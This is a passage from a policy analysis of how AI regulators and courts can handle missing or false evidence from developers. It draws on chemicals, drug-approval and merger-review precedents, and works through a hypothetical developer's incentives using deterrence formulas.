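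Article 3 would have let courts order companies to disclose or preserve evidence about high-risk AI systems. Under Article 3(5), if a defendant disobeyed, the court would have presumed that it had breached the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove, unless the defendant showed otherwise. If Norbridge had disobeyed an order to give Weber logs meant to show that it skipped a required test, the court would have presumed that it skipped the test. The Product Liability Directive's presumption is broader, because it treats the whole product as defective even if the withheld document concerns only one aspect of its safety. The AI proposal also covered disobedience of an order to preserve evidence, so it would have closed part of the gap for deleted logs.

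The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 in its effort to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law in October 2026, while Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act was enough. The AI Act and a liability law are poor substitutes for each other, because the AI Act's rules on supervision do not give an injured person the same help in court.

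Italy has since adopted a similar rule on its own. Under a decree in force since 30 September 2026, a court can order disclosure in claims for damage caused by AI systems, including claims based on fault. If a party withholds certain documents required by the AI Act without justification, the court may treat the claimant's allegations as admitted, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*. For other evidence, it may draw inferences. Because both responses are discretionary, an Italian judge can consider why the developer refused, unlike a judge applying the automatic presumption of defect.

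### Trade secrets

A developer may refuse to disclose logs because they reveal how it trains or filters its models. The directive requires courts to consider this concern when they decide how much disclosure is proportionate, and to be able to keep secrets confidential during and after the case. It does not give the defendant a general right to withhold them.

Germany's law goes further by letting a court appoint an expert to examine sensitive material, such as source code or training data, in separate proceedings. The claimant's lawyers can see this evidence, but the claimant cannot, at least initially. The court then decides how much of the expert's report to admit. A&O Shearman notes that parliament added this procedure to the government's draft, after the German chamber of commerce complained at the April hearing that the draft did too little to protect secrets.

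### The right to silence

The privilege against self-incrimination protects people from having to help prove their own guilt. EU law gives companies a limited version of it. In *Orkem* (1989), a chemical company challenged the European Commission's questions in a cartel investigation. The Court of Justice held that a company must hand over existing documents and answer factual questions, even if this helps prove a breach. But the Commission may not compel answers that amount to admitting a breach it has to prove.

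On this reasoning, a regulator could demand Norbridge's test logs and ask when it ran the tests, but could not force it to say whether releasing the model broke the law. If a statute presumed a breach whenever a company declined to answer such a question, the regulator would get the admission indirectly. A court might well object to that, so it is safer to apply the default inference to missing documents and data.

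Individuals have more protection. In *DB v Consob* (2021), Italy's financial regulator had fined a man €300,000 for insider dealing offences and €50,000 for not cooperating. He had repeatedly postponed a hearing and then refused to answer questions when he attended. The Court of Justice held that authorities may not penalise a person for refusing to give answers that could establish his liability for an offence that carries criminal penalties, or administrative penalties severe enough to count as criminal. The ruling did not excuse delaying tactics or a refusal to attend. An AI regulator may therefore need to treat an engineer's silence differently from her employer's.

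Both judgments concern public authorities that can punish. Weber is a private claimant seeking compensation, so neither judgment directly prevents a court from presuming that Norbridge's assistant is defective. Norbridge may still worry that a regulator will later use the logs against it, but under *Orkem* the regulator could usually demand existing logs anyway.

### Inferring a fact and punishing silence

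In *Hovey v. Elliott* (1897), the US Supreme Court held that a court could not disregard a party's defence merely to punish the party for disobeying an order to pay money into court. But in *Hammond Packing* (1909), it allowed a court to disregard a company's defence when the company refused to produce evidence, because the refusal suggested that the defence had no merit.

An inference rests on what the refusal suggests about the facts, so it should give way to better evidence and should not extend to matters that the missing evidence could not have shown. Because a punishment is for disobedience, it can stand even if the party later proves that its product was safe. The EU presumption has features of both. Norbridge can rebut it, but the court must apply it even if Norbridge's most likely reason for refusing was to protect a trade secret. In that case the presumption works as a penalty default,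 which may be a good reason to have it, but it is weak evidence that the assistant is unsafe.

German courts can also order disclosure from third parties, such as the supplier of a model used in another company's product. A supplier that refuses without a legal excuse may face penalties, but the court does not presume that the other company's product is defective. Korean pipe makers had no such protection when the US Department of Commerce raised their duties because a steel supplier had not cooperated.

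## Treating a product as high-risk until its maker proves otherwise

The EU's presumption of a defect applies when a manufacturer has disobeyed a court order. Other rules keep a product off the market, or place it in a stricter class, until its maker supplies evidence about it, even if the maker has done nothing wrong. Missing evidence therefore counts against the maker. Regulators of chemicals and medicines have worked this way for decades, and the EU AI Act contains a milder version.

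### No data, no market

Article 5 of REACH, the EU's 2006 chemicals law, is titled "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year generally has to register it first with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The company must submit a dossier on the substance's hazards and uses, and larger volumes require more tests.

ECHA first checks only that the dossier is complete. REACH expressly excludes the quality of the data from this check, and a company that hears no objection within three weeks may go ahead. ECHA later examines some dossiers in depth, and the law originally required it to examine at least 5% in each tonnage band.

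Many of the dossiers were poor. ECHA's *REACH Evaluation Joint Action Plan* cites a German review of 3,800 dossiers on high-volume substances, which found that a third met the information requirements and a third probably did not. The reviewers could not classify the rest. For substances between 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year, the German Environment Agency's *REACH Compliance* (2020) found that at least 24% of the entries on particular hazards did not meet the requirements.

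The German risk assessment institute BfR found that companies submitted something other than the standard test for about 70% of the hazards it assessed. REACH allows this, partly to spare animals. A company may, for instance, argue that its substance will behave like a similar one. But the arguments were often weak, and ECHA complains that they take longer to check than test results. An AI developer could similarly argue that its new model is safe because the previous version was.

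The results of ECHA's own checks look even worse. It found faults in 61% of the checks it concluded in 2013, according to its *REACH Evaluation Report 2013*, and asked for more information in 211 of 286 checks in 2018, according to the Food Packaging Forum. However, ECHA picks dossiers that look suspicious, so the German reviews are a better guide to the average dossier.

When ECHA finds a gap, it orders the company to fill it. In 2024 it followed up such orders for 241 substances. Companies had supplied the information in about 70% of cases, and ECHA referred the rest to national authorities (National Law Review, *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers*, 2025). Sales can continue in the meantime. ECHA (2019) said it has no legal power to take a product off the market because of a failed check. *Chemical Evaluation report*, by the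 EEB, a network of environmental campaigners, found that authorities needed more data on 126 of 196 substances under a separate, deeper review. Requests for these data stretched the review to between seven and nine years, while people remained exposed.

The Commission had planned to let ECHA revoke deficient registrations, according to ChemRadar's *EU REACH Comprehensive Revision Plan (REACH 2.0) Put on Hold*. It abandoned the wider reform in April 2026, as National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reports.

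REACH therefore disadvantages a company for missing data only until it registers. After that, the company benefits from delay, because it can sell the substance while ECHA asks for better evidence. A licence for AI models would have the same weakness if the regulator checked only whether Norbridge had filled in every section of a form. One remedy is to make the licence lapse automatically if the developer misses a deadline for correcting its evidence.

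### Suspending review when data prove unreliable

The FDA's Application Integrity Policy deals with false answers, which REACH's completeness check will usually miss. It grew out of a scandal in the late 1980s, when investigators found that eleven makers of generic drugs had falsified data and four FDA employees had taken illegal payments. The FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991) sets out the procedure:

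1. The FDA investigates wrongful acts, such as false statements or bribes, and works out which applications they may have affected.
2. If there is a significant question about the reliability of the data, it generally stops the scientific review of those applications while it checks whether the data are valid.
3. If it cannot resolve the question, it does not approve the product.
4. If it finds that fraud has made the data unreliable, it ordinarily refuses or withdraws approval, even if the company offers replacement data. The company has to file a new application that identifies the false parts of the old one, and a top executive has to certify it.
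5. To regain the FDA's trust, the company has to remove the people involved from positions of authority over such matters, bring in outside consultants and carry out a written plan. The FDA then inspects it again.

The fourth step matters most for deterrence. If a company could swap in honest data after the FDA caught it lying, it would risk little more than having to run the test it should have run in the first place. For a similar reason, trade investigators don't let exporters rewrite their answers during an inspection.

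The policy does depend on wrongdoing, but the FDA can suspend an application without showing that its data are false or that the drug is unsafe. In 2009 it suspended applications that relied on data from a plant in India owned by Ranbaxy, a maker of generic drugs, after finding falsified test results. It did not suspend applications that contained no data from that plant. The FDA (2009) had no evidence that the Ranbaxy drugs sold in the United States failed their specifications, and it advised patients to keep taking them. Ranbaxy pleaded guilty in 2013 and agreed to pay $500 million over a wider set of violations, including false statements to the agency, according to the FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma*.

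The suspension can last for many years. The Ranbaxy plant was still on the FDA's *Application Integrity Policy List* in August 2026, alongside ten other firms, five of which had gone out of business. The FDA added Hill Dermaceuticals in 2011 and kept it on the list for ten years. It has added no other firm since 2011, which could mean that the policy deters fraud or that the FDA now prefers other measures.

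One of those measures is to reject all data from a particular laboratory. Makers of medical devices often pay outside laboratories to test their products. In 2025 the FDA announced that it would reject all study data from two Chinese laboratories, Mid-Link and SDWH, until they dealt with its concerns about copied and falsified results. Such a rejection also hurts manufacturers that hired the laboratories in good faith. The FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity* acknowledges that these decisions may delay patients' access to new devices.

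In a letter to a third laboratory, CCIC Huatongwei in Suzhou, the FDA (2026) described signs of invented data: guinea pigs had gained weight in improbably straight lines, and handwritten notes were identical across studies. The FDA had already asked the laboratory for any reason why this should not cast doubt on all its data. The laboratory blamed inadequate training and pointed to a pathologist who had since resigned. The FDA found no plausible reason in the reply.

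Much of this evidence came from comparing reports across studies, which a manufacturer with only one report could not have done. An AI regulator could make similar comparisons across developers, which is a reason to ask them for raw results, not just average scores. The regulator might also have to decide how to treat honest developers if an evaluation company that tested all their models proved unreliable.

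### Extra safety factors for missing tests

Toxicologists often derive a safe daily dose for people from the highest dose that did no harm in animal tests. They divide it by 10 because people may be more sensitive than the animals, and by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may divide it further if important studies are missing. Under its guidance, the extra factor is often 3 if either a study of harm before birth or a study over two generations of animals is missing, and can be 10 if both are.

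Suppose rats showed no harm at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, and any further studies would find nothing worse.

| Studies of harm to offspring | Divide by | Safe daily dose for people, per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Both available | 10 × 10 = 100 | 0.5 mg |
| One missing | 10 × 10 × 3 = 300 | 0.17 mg |
| Both missing | 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 | 0.05 mg |

The EPA can set a limit without accusing the manufacturer of hiding anything, and the manufacturer can raise the limit tenfold by paying for both studies. But if those studies showed that offspring were unharmed only up to 1 mg, the limit would fall to 0.01 mg, five times stricter than the limit with both studies missing. A manufacturer that expects such a result does better by not running the studies, as Eastmoor does by skipping its pathogen test. The default gives a manufacturer a reason to test only if it expects the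 no-harm dose to stay above 5 mg. If the true dose is lower, the default limit is also too lenient to protect people.

A 1996 federal law requires the EPA, when it regulates pesticides, to apply an extra tenfold safety margin to protect infants and children. The agency may use a different margin only if reliable data show that it would be safe.

These factors are based on experience with many chemicals, for which toxicologists can compare results from short and long studies, or from different species. AI regulators have no comparable record. If Norbridge's model completes 20% of the pathogen tasks in a quick test, nobody can say with confidence whether a thorough test would give 25% or 90%, so multiplying the score by three would be arbitrary. A regulator could still leave a margin by requiring safeguards at a much lower score than the one that worries it, and relaxing that requirement for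 developers that run the thorough test.

### The AI Act's compute threshold

The AI Act calls some AI systems "high-risk" because of what people use them for, such as hiring or policing. It separately classifies some general-purpose models as having "systemic risk", based on what they can do and how widely they could affect society. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues point out in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that systemic risk can arise before anyone has put the model to a particular use.

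Under Article 51, a model belongs in the systemic-risk category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Because that is hard to measure, the law presumes it when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training text). If Norbridge trains a model with 300 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens, the total is:

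6 × (3 × 10^11) × (6 × 10^12) = 1.08 × 10^25

Norbridge's model is just over the threshold. With half as much text, it would fall well below.

Article 52 requires Norbridge to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Since companies plan large training runs in advance, Norbridge will often know before training ends. With its notification, it may argue that the model, despite meeting the condition, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It might show, for example, that training went badly and left the model far behind its rivals. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated, the model stays in the systemic-risk category.

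If Norbridge doesn't notify, the Commission may itself designate the model when it finds out. It can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria, in Annex XIII of the Act, include the model's size, its training data, its test results and its autonomy. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Kierans and colleagues find it unclear how the Commission would apply most of the other criteria. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

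A provider in this category must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It does not need approval before releasing the model, although the AI Office has a separate enforcement power to restrict the model's sale.

The presumption is therefore a weaker default than REACH's. It is also narrower, because it determines which duties Norbridge has but not whether the model can help someone make a pathogen. Norbridge could notify on time, accept the classification and still leave out the worst test result. The Commission also largely depends on developers to report how much computation they used, although the scale of a company's data centres gives outsiders some basis for an estimate.

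Kierans and colleagues quoted the figure of 10^25 in June 2025, and the Commission's guidelines for providers used it the following month. The Commission can change it by delegated act, without a new law, so a developer near the line should check for later amendments. A fixed figure becomes less accurate over time. As developers learn to get the same performance from less computation, some capable models stay below it, while models that are no longer among the most advanced remain above it.

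### Developers that assume the worst about their own models

Some developers apply a similar default to themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards before a system rated "High" is released. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, in July 2025, it treated the system as High for biological and chemical risks, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High for cybersecurity, again as a precaution.

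On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. It confirmed the Critical classification on 1 September, so the precaution had put stricter controls in place more than three weeks earlier. Two days after the confirmation, OpenAI began a limited release with restrictions on the model's cyber capabilities. One case cannot show how often such precautions prove necessary. The absence of a disaster with ChatGPT agent might mean that the safeguards worked or that the system was never capable enough to need them.

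OpenAI in effect put the burden of proof on itself by requiring evidence that the danger was absent before it would relax its safeguards. But it also wrote the levels, ran the tests and decided how much evidence was enough. A competitor with the same results could decide that they were enough and save the cost of the safeguards.

A law could adopt the default and take that last choice away from the developer. It could require each developer to report whether it had ruled out a dangerous capability, found it, or been unable to tell, and impose the same safeguards in the last two cases. Calloway, whose low score nobody can confirm, could then answer honestly without being found at fault. It would still have to pay for the safeguards, and the regulator would still need to set a standard for ruling a capability out.

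### Safety cases as a condition of training or release

A developer can use a safety case to argue that it has met such a standard. After the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain barred companies from operating an offshore installation until the regulator had accepted a safety case for it. Kierans and colleagues note that the nuclear industry also uses safety cases and that researchers have begun to adapt them to AI.

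Norbridge's safety case for releasing its model might look like this:

- *Main claim:* the release will not significantly increase the chance that an untrained person makes a dangerous pathogen.
- *Ability:* the model fails at essential steps, even when specialists spend weeks trying to get help from it.
- *Safeguards:* filters block most of the requests with which it could help, and outside testers rarely get past them.
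- *Response:* Norbridge can detect attempts at misuse and close the accounts involved.
- *Limits:* the case no longer holds if Norbridge gives the model new tools or somebody steals a copy.

If Norbridge has no evidence about its filters, the regulator can see which part of the argument fails and ask whether the rest is strong enough without it. But if Norbridge leaves out the one test in which the model gave real help, the claim about the model's ability still looks sound.

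To cover models that a company uses only internally, lawmakers could require a safety case before training, but Norbridge would then have no finished model to test. It would have to argue from smaller models, the planned amount of computation and its security measures. A permit in stages would partly solve this. Norbridge would train up to an agreed point, test the unfinished model and update its safety case before continuing. The regulator would have to review each stage quickly, because expensive computers may sit idle during the review. The AI Act does not make training or release depend on the AI Office accepting a safety case.

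### What these defaults cost

Any default that blocks products for lack of evidence will block some safe ones. Suppose that delaying Norbridge's model by three months for more tests costs the company and its customers €30 million, but would prevent €3 billion of harm if the model were dangerous. The delay is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1%, since 1% of €3 billion is €30 million. If the harm were only €60 million, the chance would have to exceed 50%. The case for a strict default is therefore strongest for the gravest dangers and much weaker for ordinary faults that a company can correct after release.

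The FDA's *AIP Procedures* allow the agency to continue reviewing a suspended application if this is clearly in the interest of public health. An AI law might need a similar exception, for example for a model that finds security flaws criminals are already exploiting. But the exception would give developers a reason to make their products seem indispensable.

A second drawback is paperwork that satisfies the rule without making the product safer. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 concluded that the people preparing its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because the type had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found formal compliance alongside "strategic overlooking"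 of uncomfortable knowledge in Japanese nuclear power before the Fukushima disaster.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) warns that specific rules for AI can encourage box-ticking, although they are easier to enforce than broad principles. It recommends starting mainly with principles, under close oversight, and moving towards rules as knowledge improves. This approach is sensible for the content of a safety case but harder to apply to the high-risk default, because a developer needs to know in advance exactly which missing evidence will keep its model off the market.

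The last difficulty is deciding the worst case. The regulator in the Norbridge example could choose 40% because a comparable model had completed that share of the tasks. But if Norbridge's new model is more capable than any before it, earlier scores do not set an upper limit. The regulator would have to block every new leading model if it assumed that such models can do anything, but it would miss the danger it was trying to detect if it assumed that each one resembles the last.

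The regulator can avoid choosing a number by placing an untested model in the strictest existing class, as OpenAI does when it cannot rule out a level. Norbridge then knows which safeguards to use and has a reason to run the tests. Those safeguards may still be inadequate if the model can do something that the designers of the class did not anticipate.

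## Fines for silence and for false answers

If a regulator puts untested models in the strictest class by default, a developer can get out of that class by testing its model and getting good results, or by falsely claiming to have done so. The regulator therefore also needs to penalize false answers.

### When the truth costs less

Suppose Norbridge's pathogen tests went badly. If it reports this honestly, the regulator will order safeguards and a delay that cost Norbridge €500 million. Call this cost H. If Norbridge reports a good result instead, there is a chance, p, that the regulator will find out. Norbridge then has to bear H after all, plus a fine, F. The average cost of lying is therefore:

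*p × (H + F)*

The truth costs H, so it is at least as cheap as the lie when p × (H + F) is at least H. Rearranged, this gives the smallest fine that deters:

*F = H × (1 − p) ÷ p*

If the regulator has a 20% chance of catching a lie, F has to be €500 million × 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or €2 billion. That is four times the cost of honesty, because four lies succeed for every one the regulator catches.

Most laws cap such fines at a share of the company's turnover. Norbridge has a turnover of €20 billion a year, so a 3% cap, like the one in the AI Act for general-purpose models, would limit its fine to €600 million. That is enough to deter lying only if the regulator catches at least 45% of lies.

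| Chance that the regulator finds the lie | Smallest fine that deters | Share of Norbridge's turnover |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | €9.5 billion | 47.5% |
| 20% | €2 billion | 10% |
| 45% | €611 million | 3.1% |
| 50% | €500 million | 2.5% |
| 80% | €125 million | 0.6% |

The formula assumes that a company still pays H in full when the regulator catches it. But if the model has been on sale for a year by then, the delay can no longer hurt Norbridge. If the company avoids H entirely, lying costs it only p × F on average, and the fine needed when p is 20% rises to €2.5 billion. But lost customers and a damaged reputation work like an extra fine.

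Lowering H, the cost of honesty, also reduces the necessary fine. At a 20% chance of discovery, each €100 million cut from H reduces the fine by €400 million. Kolt and colleagues suggest safe harbours that protect developers from liability arising from what they report. Keeping trade secrets confidential has a similar effect. But the regulator shouldn't lower H by relaxing the safeguards it requires, since those safeguards are why it asks for the information.

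The chance of discovery depends on people whose job is to look for false answers, and paying them by results can backfire. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models private regulators that check AI companies, where each company sees how good its regulator is before deciding how careful to be. If the government pays these regulators only for catching unsafe companies, good checking makes the companies behave, so the regulators have nothing to catch and no reason to keep spending money on good checks. The paper recommends paying regulators unless they miss something they should have found. Its model concerns unsafe development, but auditors who earned a bounty for each false report they caught would face the same problem.

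### Why the order of penalties matters

Norbridge can also say nothing. The table compares its three choices under different rules, with a €600 million fine for a lie the regulator discovers.

| Rule | Honest bad report | Silence | Lie, on average | Norbridge's cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence brings a fine of €200m and nothing else; the regulator finds 20% of lies | €500m | €200m | 0.2 × €1,100m = €220m | Silence |
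| Silence brings the same safeguards as a bad report, plus a fine of €100m; the regulator finds 20% of lies | €500m | €600m | €220m | Lie |
| The same, but the regulator finds 60% of lies | €500m | €600m | 0.6 × €1,100m = €660m | Honest report |

If legislators toughen only the rule on silence, Norbridge moves from the first row to the second. This leaves the regulator worse off, because it now believes a false test result instead of knowing that it has none.

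An honest report of a bad result should therefore cost a developer the least, silence more, and a lie the most. The difference between silence and lying matters even when honesty costs least, because some developers will still conceal a bad result out of fear or miscalculation. The regulator is better off if they stay silent, because it can see that they haven't answered. A late answer should also cost less than no answer. Otherwise, a developer that has missed the deadline has no reason to reply.

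### Requests, orders and daily penalties

EU merger law distinguishes silence from false answers by using two kinds of request. A company does not have to answer a simple request for information, but the European Commission can fine it up to 1% of its turnover for an incorrect or misleading reply. If the Commission makes the request by formal decision, the company must answer, and the Commission can also fine it for an incomplete or late reply and charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each working day of delay.

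Simple requests work in merger reviews because the company needs approval. If it doesn't answer, the Commission can issue a binding decision and suspend its review deadline, which delays the deal. An AI regulator can't delay a release this way if the developer doesn't need permission, so it would need to move quickly to a binding order.

For Norbridge, 5% of average daily turnover is about €2.7 million. At that rate, daily penalties would take about 180 days to reach the €500 million that an honest answer would cost. They are useful against a slow or disorganised developer, but a weak threat to one hiding a very bad result. If any reply stops the penalties, the developer also has an incentive to answer falsely. The law can instead keep them running until the developer supplies a complete and correct answer, and if an answer later turns out to be false, charge for the days since it was given.

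Britain's first fines under its Online Safety Act were small. In October 2025 Ofcom, the regulator, fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring requests for information, and added £100 a day for up to 60 days. 4chan could owe at most £26,000, and its lawyer said it would not pay. In December 2025 the European Commission issued its first fine under the EU's comparable law, the Digital Services Act. It fined the social network X €120 million for breaking the law's transparency duties, partly by obstructing researchers' access to data. The fine was not for what X had told the Commission.

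### Three false answers in merger reviews

Under rules from 1989, the Commission imposed only token fines for false information. Cleary Gottlieb (2017) cites a €50,000 fine on the drug company Sanofi. Rules adopted in 2004 raised the maximum fine to 1% of turnover, but the Commission did not use them against a company for false information until 2017.

That company, Facebook, told the Commission when it bought WhatsApp in 2014 that it could not reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically. Two years later, WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers to their Facebook identities. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017), matching was already technically possible in 2014, and Facebook's staff knew it.

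General Electric (GE) notified the European Commission in January 2017 that it planned to buy LM, a maker of wind turbine blades. GE said it was not developing any offshore turbine more powerful than its existing 6-megawatt one, but it was developing a 12-megawatt turbine and already marketing it. Nine days later, a customer wrote to the Commission unprompted and described GE's plans. GE withdrew its notification and filed a corrected one, and the Commission approved the deal. In *Case M.8436* (2019), the Commission fined GE €52 million for the false statement.

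Sigma-Aldrich, a chemicals company, had more to lose by disclosing the truth. To get approval for its sale to Merck in 2015, it had to give up its European business in solvents and related chemicals, including the related research. It did not tell the European Commission about iCap, a bottle cap that exchanges data with laboratory instruments, and Honeywell acquired the business without it. *Just How Honest Does One Have to be with the Commission?* (Vande Walle, 2022) reports that Honeywell noticed the omission and complained. The Commission fined Sigma-Aldrich €7.5 million in 2021 and concluded that it would have required the transfer of iCap if it had known about the project.

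| Company | What it concealed | How the Commission learned of it | Fine | Share of yearly turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | That it could match accounts | WhatsApp's own announcement | €110m | About 0.44% |
| General Electric | A larger turbine | A customer's letter | €52m | 0.05% |
| Sigma-Aldrich | iCap | A complaint from the buyer | €7.5m | 0.36% |

Vande Walle found no explanation from the Commission of why Sigma-Aldrich's fine was so much lower than the others. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright attributes the lower fine to the company's smaller turnover and considers its breach the most serious of the three. The percentages support this, since Sigma-Aldrich paid about seven times as large a share of its turnover as GE. (The Facebook percentage assumes that the 0.22% factor Sigma-Aldrich cited in its defence applied to each of Facebook's two breaches.) All three fines were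 well below the 1% limit, which for GE was more than €1 billion.

For a company that expects a 20% chance of discovery, a fine of €7.5 million outweighs only a gain of less than €2 million. The Commission did not publish its figure for the value of iCap. Even after the Commission caught it, Sigma-Aldrich did not lose everything it would have lost by being honest. Three months after learning of the investigation, it gave Honeywell a licence to use iCap, but the licence was not exclusive, so Sigma-Aldrich and Merck could go on using iCap themselves. According to Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2021), the Commission could have revoked its approval of the merger, but it only imposed the fine. Undoing a $17 billion takeover would have deterred other companies far more, though it would also have hurt employees and customers who had done nothing wrong.

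The other two cases fit the formula less well. The Commission had found Facebook's deal acceptable even if Facebook could match accounts, and it approved GE's deal without conditions once it knew about the turbine. Neither company had much to gain from its false answer, at least in hindsight. They may have overestimated how much the truth would hurt their deals, or been careless. The Commission fined them anyway, which makes sense for deterrence because a company decides what to disclose before it knows how the review will end.

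The European Commission did not discover the falsehood through its own checks in any of these cases. It admitted that it would probably not have learned the truth about GE without the customer's letter. GE had to describe its turbine to customers to sell it, and Facebook could not use account matching without telling users. But a developer that has concealed a pathogen test may never have a commercial reason to mention it, so the chance of discovery could be much lower. Even in merger reviews, nobody knows how many false answers the Commission has missed.

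### When the permit matters more than the fine

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet and injuring her severely.

Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise told some regulators that its car had stopped after hitting a pedestrian, but left out that the car had dragged her. Cruise met several agencies the day after the crash and meant to play them the full video, but a poor connection sometimes prevented this. According to a summary by Luu, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) claimed that it saw only part of the video and said it learned about the dragging from another agency.

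Cruise's fines were small, totaling about $2.1 million. *Cruise admits to filing false report to sway federal probe* (Bend Bulletin, 2024) reports that the company paid $500,000 under an agreement with federal prosecutors, in which it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. It also owed $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency and $112,500 to California's utilities commission.

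The DMV did Cruise far more damage by suspending its driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. Cruise then paused its driverless service in every city, and the chief executive and other senior managers left, according to OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024). In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. We cannot attribute all of this to the incomplete account. Cruise itself said that the failure to disclose the dragging was only part of the DMV's reason for the suspension, and dragging an injured person would have been a safety problem even if Cruise had reported it fully.

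Staying quiet was unlikely to work, since there was video of the crash and several agencies were sharing information. A law firm hired by Cruise found that the company's leaders had not intended to deceive anyone. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). These findings deserve some scepticism because General Motors was also the firm's client and its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions, as the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out. Cruise made its admission to prosecutors later that year. But if the law firm was even partly right, a larger fine would have deterred Cruise only by making it organise its reporting better beforehand. Kolt and colleagues expect sanctions for negligent misreporting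 to have this effect on AI developers.

### Making somebody sign

The executive who decides what a company's report leaves out may earn a bonus if the model launches on time, while shareholders pay the fine. Suppose the bonus is €3 million and the chance of discovery is 20%. By the same formula, the executive needs to face a personal loss worth €12 million on top of losing the bonus. A fine on Norbridge may not cost her anything, but a prison sentence or a ban from the industry could be as bad for her as losing that much.

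GE's representative signed a declaration that the information in its notification was true, correct and complete to the best of their knowledge. The signature helped the Commission show that GE knew its obligations, but the Commission fined GE and not the representative. GE argued that it had relied on its lawyers, and the Commission replied that this was no excuse.

Other laws penalise individuals. Since 2002, chief executives and chief financial officers of American listed companies have had to certify their financial reports, and they risk up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying a false one. When Ofcom requests information under Britain's Online Safety Act, it can require the company to name a senior manager responsible for the answer. That manager can be prosecuted for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a false answer.

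The British approach addresses an obvious way to avoid personal liability, which is to have someone who knows nothing sign the report. An AI law could likewise require the signatory to have authority over testing and to ask the engineers whether any results are missing. The law would also have to respect the signatory's right to silence. If signatories risk prison for honest mistakes, companies may struggle to find competent people willing to sign.

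### Discounts for owning up

Suppose Norbridge's head of testing discovers in June that the report the company filed in March was false. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed that a regulator can encourage companies to report such violations by reducing the penalty for those that do, without weakening deterrence. If the fine is €600 million and the chance of discovery is 20%, staying quiet costs €120 million on average. A company will report itself if the penalty for doing so is slightly less than €120 million. Breaking the rule still costs nearly as much as before, and the regulator saves the cost of investigating companies that have reported themselves.

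Norbridge's case is harder because correcting the report also brings €500 million in safeguards and delay. Staying quiet costs it €220 million on average, so it will not correct the report even if the regulator waives the fine. If the regulator finds 60% of lies, staying quiet costs €660 million on average, and Norbridge will come forward if the reduced fine is below €160 million. A discount therefore works only if the regulator also has a good chance of discovering the lie.

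The regulator shouldn't routinely waive the whole fine when a developer corrects a false report. Otherwise a developer could file a false report and correct it without penalty when discovery looked likely. A better rule would reduce the fine only for corrections that arrive before an investigation starts, with smaller reductions for later corrections.

Facebook, by contrast, got its discount for cooperating after the European Commission had accused it. It admitted negligence and gave up its right to a hearing, which the Commission treated as a mitigating factor. This saved officials some work, but Facebook did not reveal the falsehood. GE turned down a similar arrangement and got no reduction for accepting responsibility and apologising.

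Sigma-Aldrich argued that it would hardly have hidden iCap on purpose, since it had voluntarily corrected a more valuable mistake in its list of products for sale. The Commission was not persuaded, because the product codes were public and Honeywell or a customer could easily have spotted that mistake, whereas iCap was secret.

A British case came closer to real self-reporting. The operator of OnlyFans, a site known for pornography, had told Ofcom that its facial age check challenged anybody who looked younger than 23, but the actual setting was 20. The company informed Ofcom after its supplier told it about the error, and in March 2025 Ofcom fined it £1.05 million under the rules that preceded the Online Safety Act. AI developers could make the same kind of mistake about a model's filters, and the regulator would depend on them to report it.

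### Answers written by lawyers

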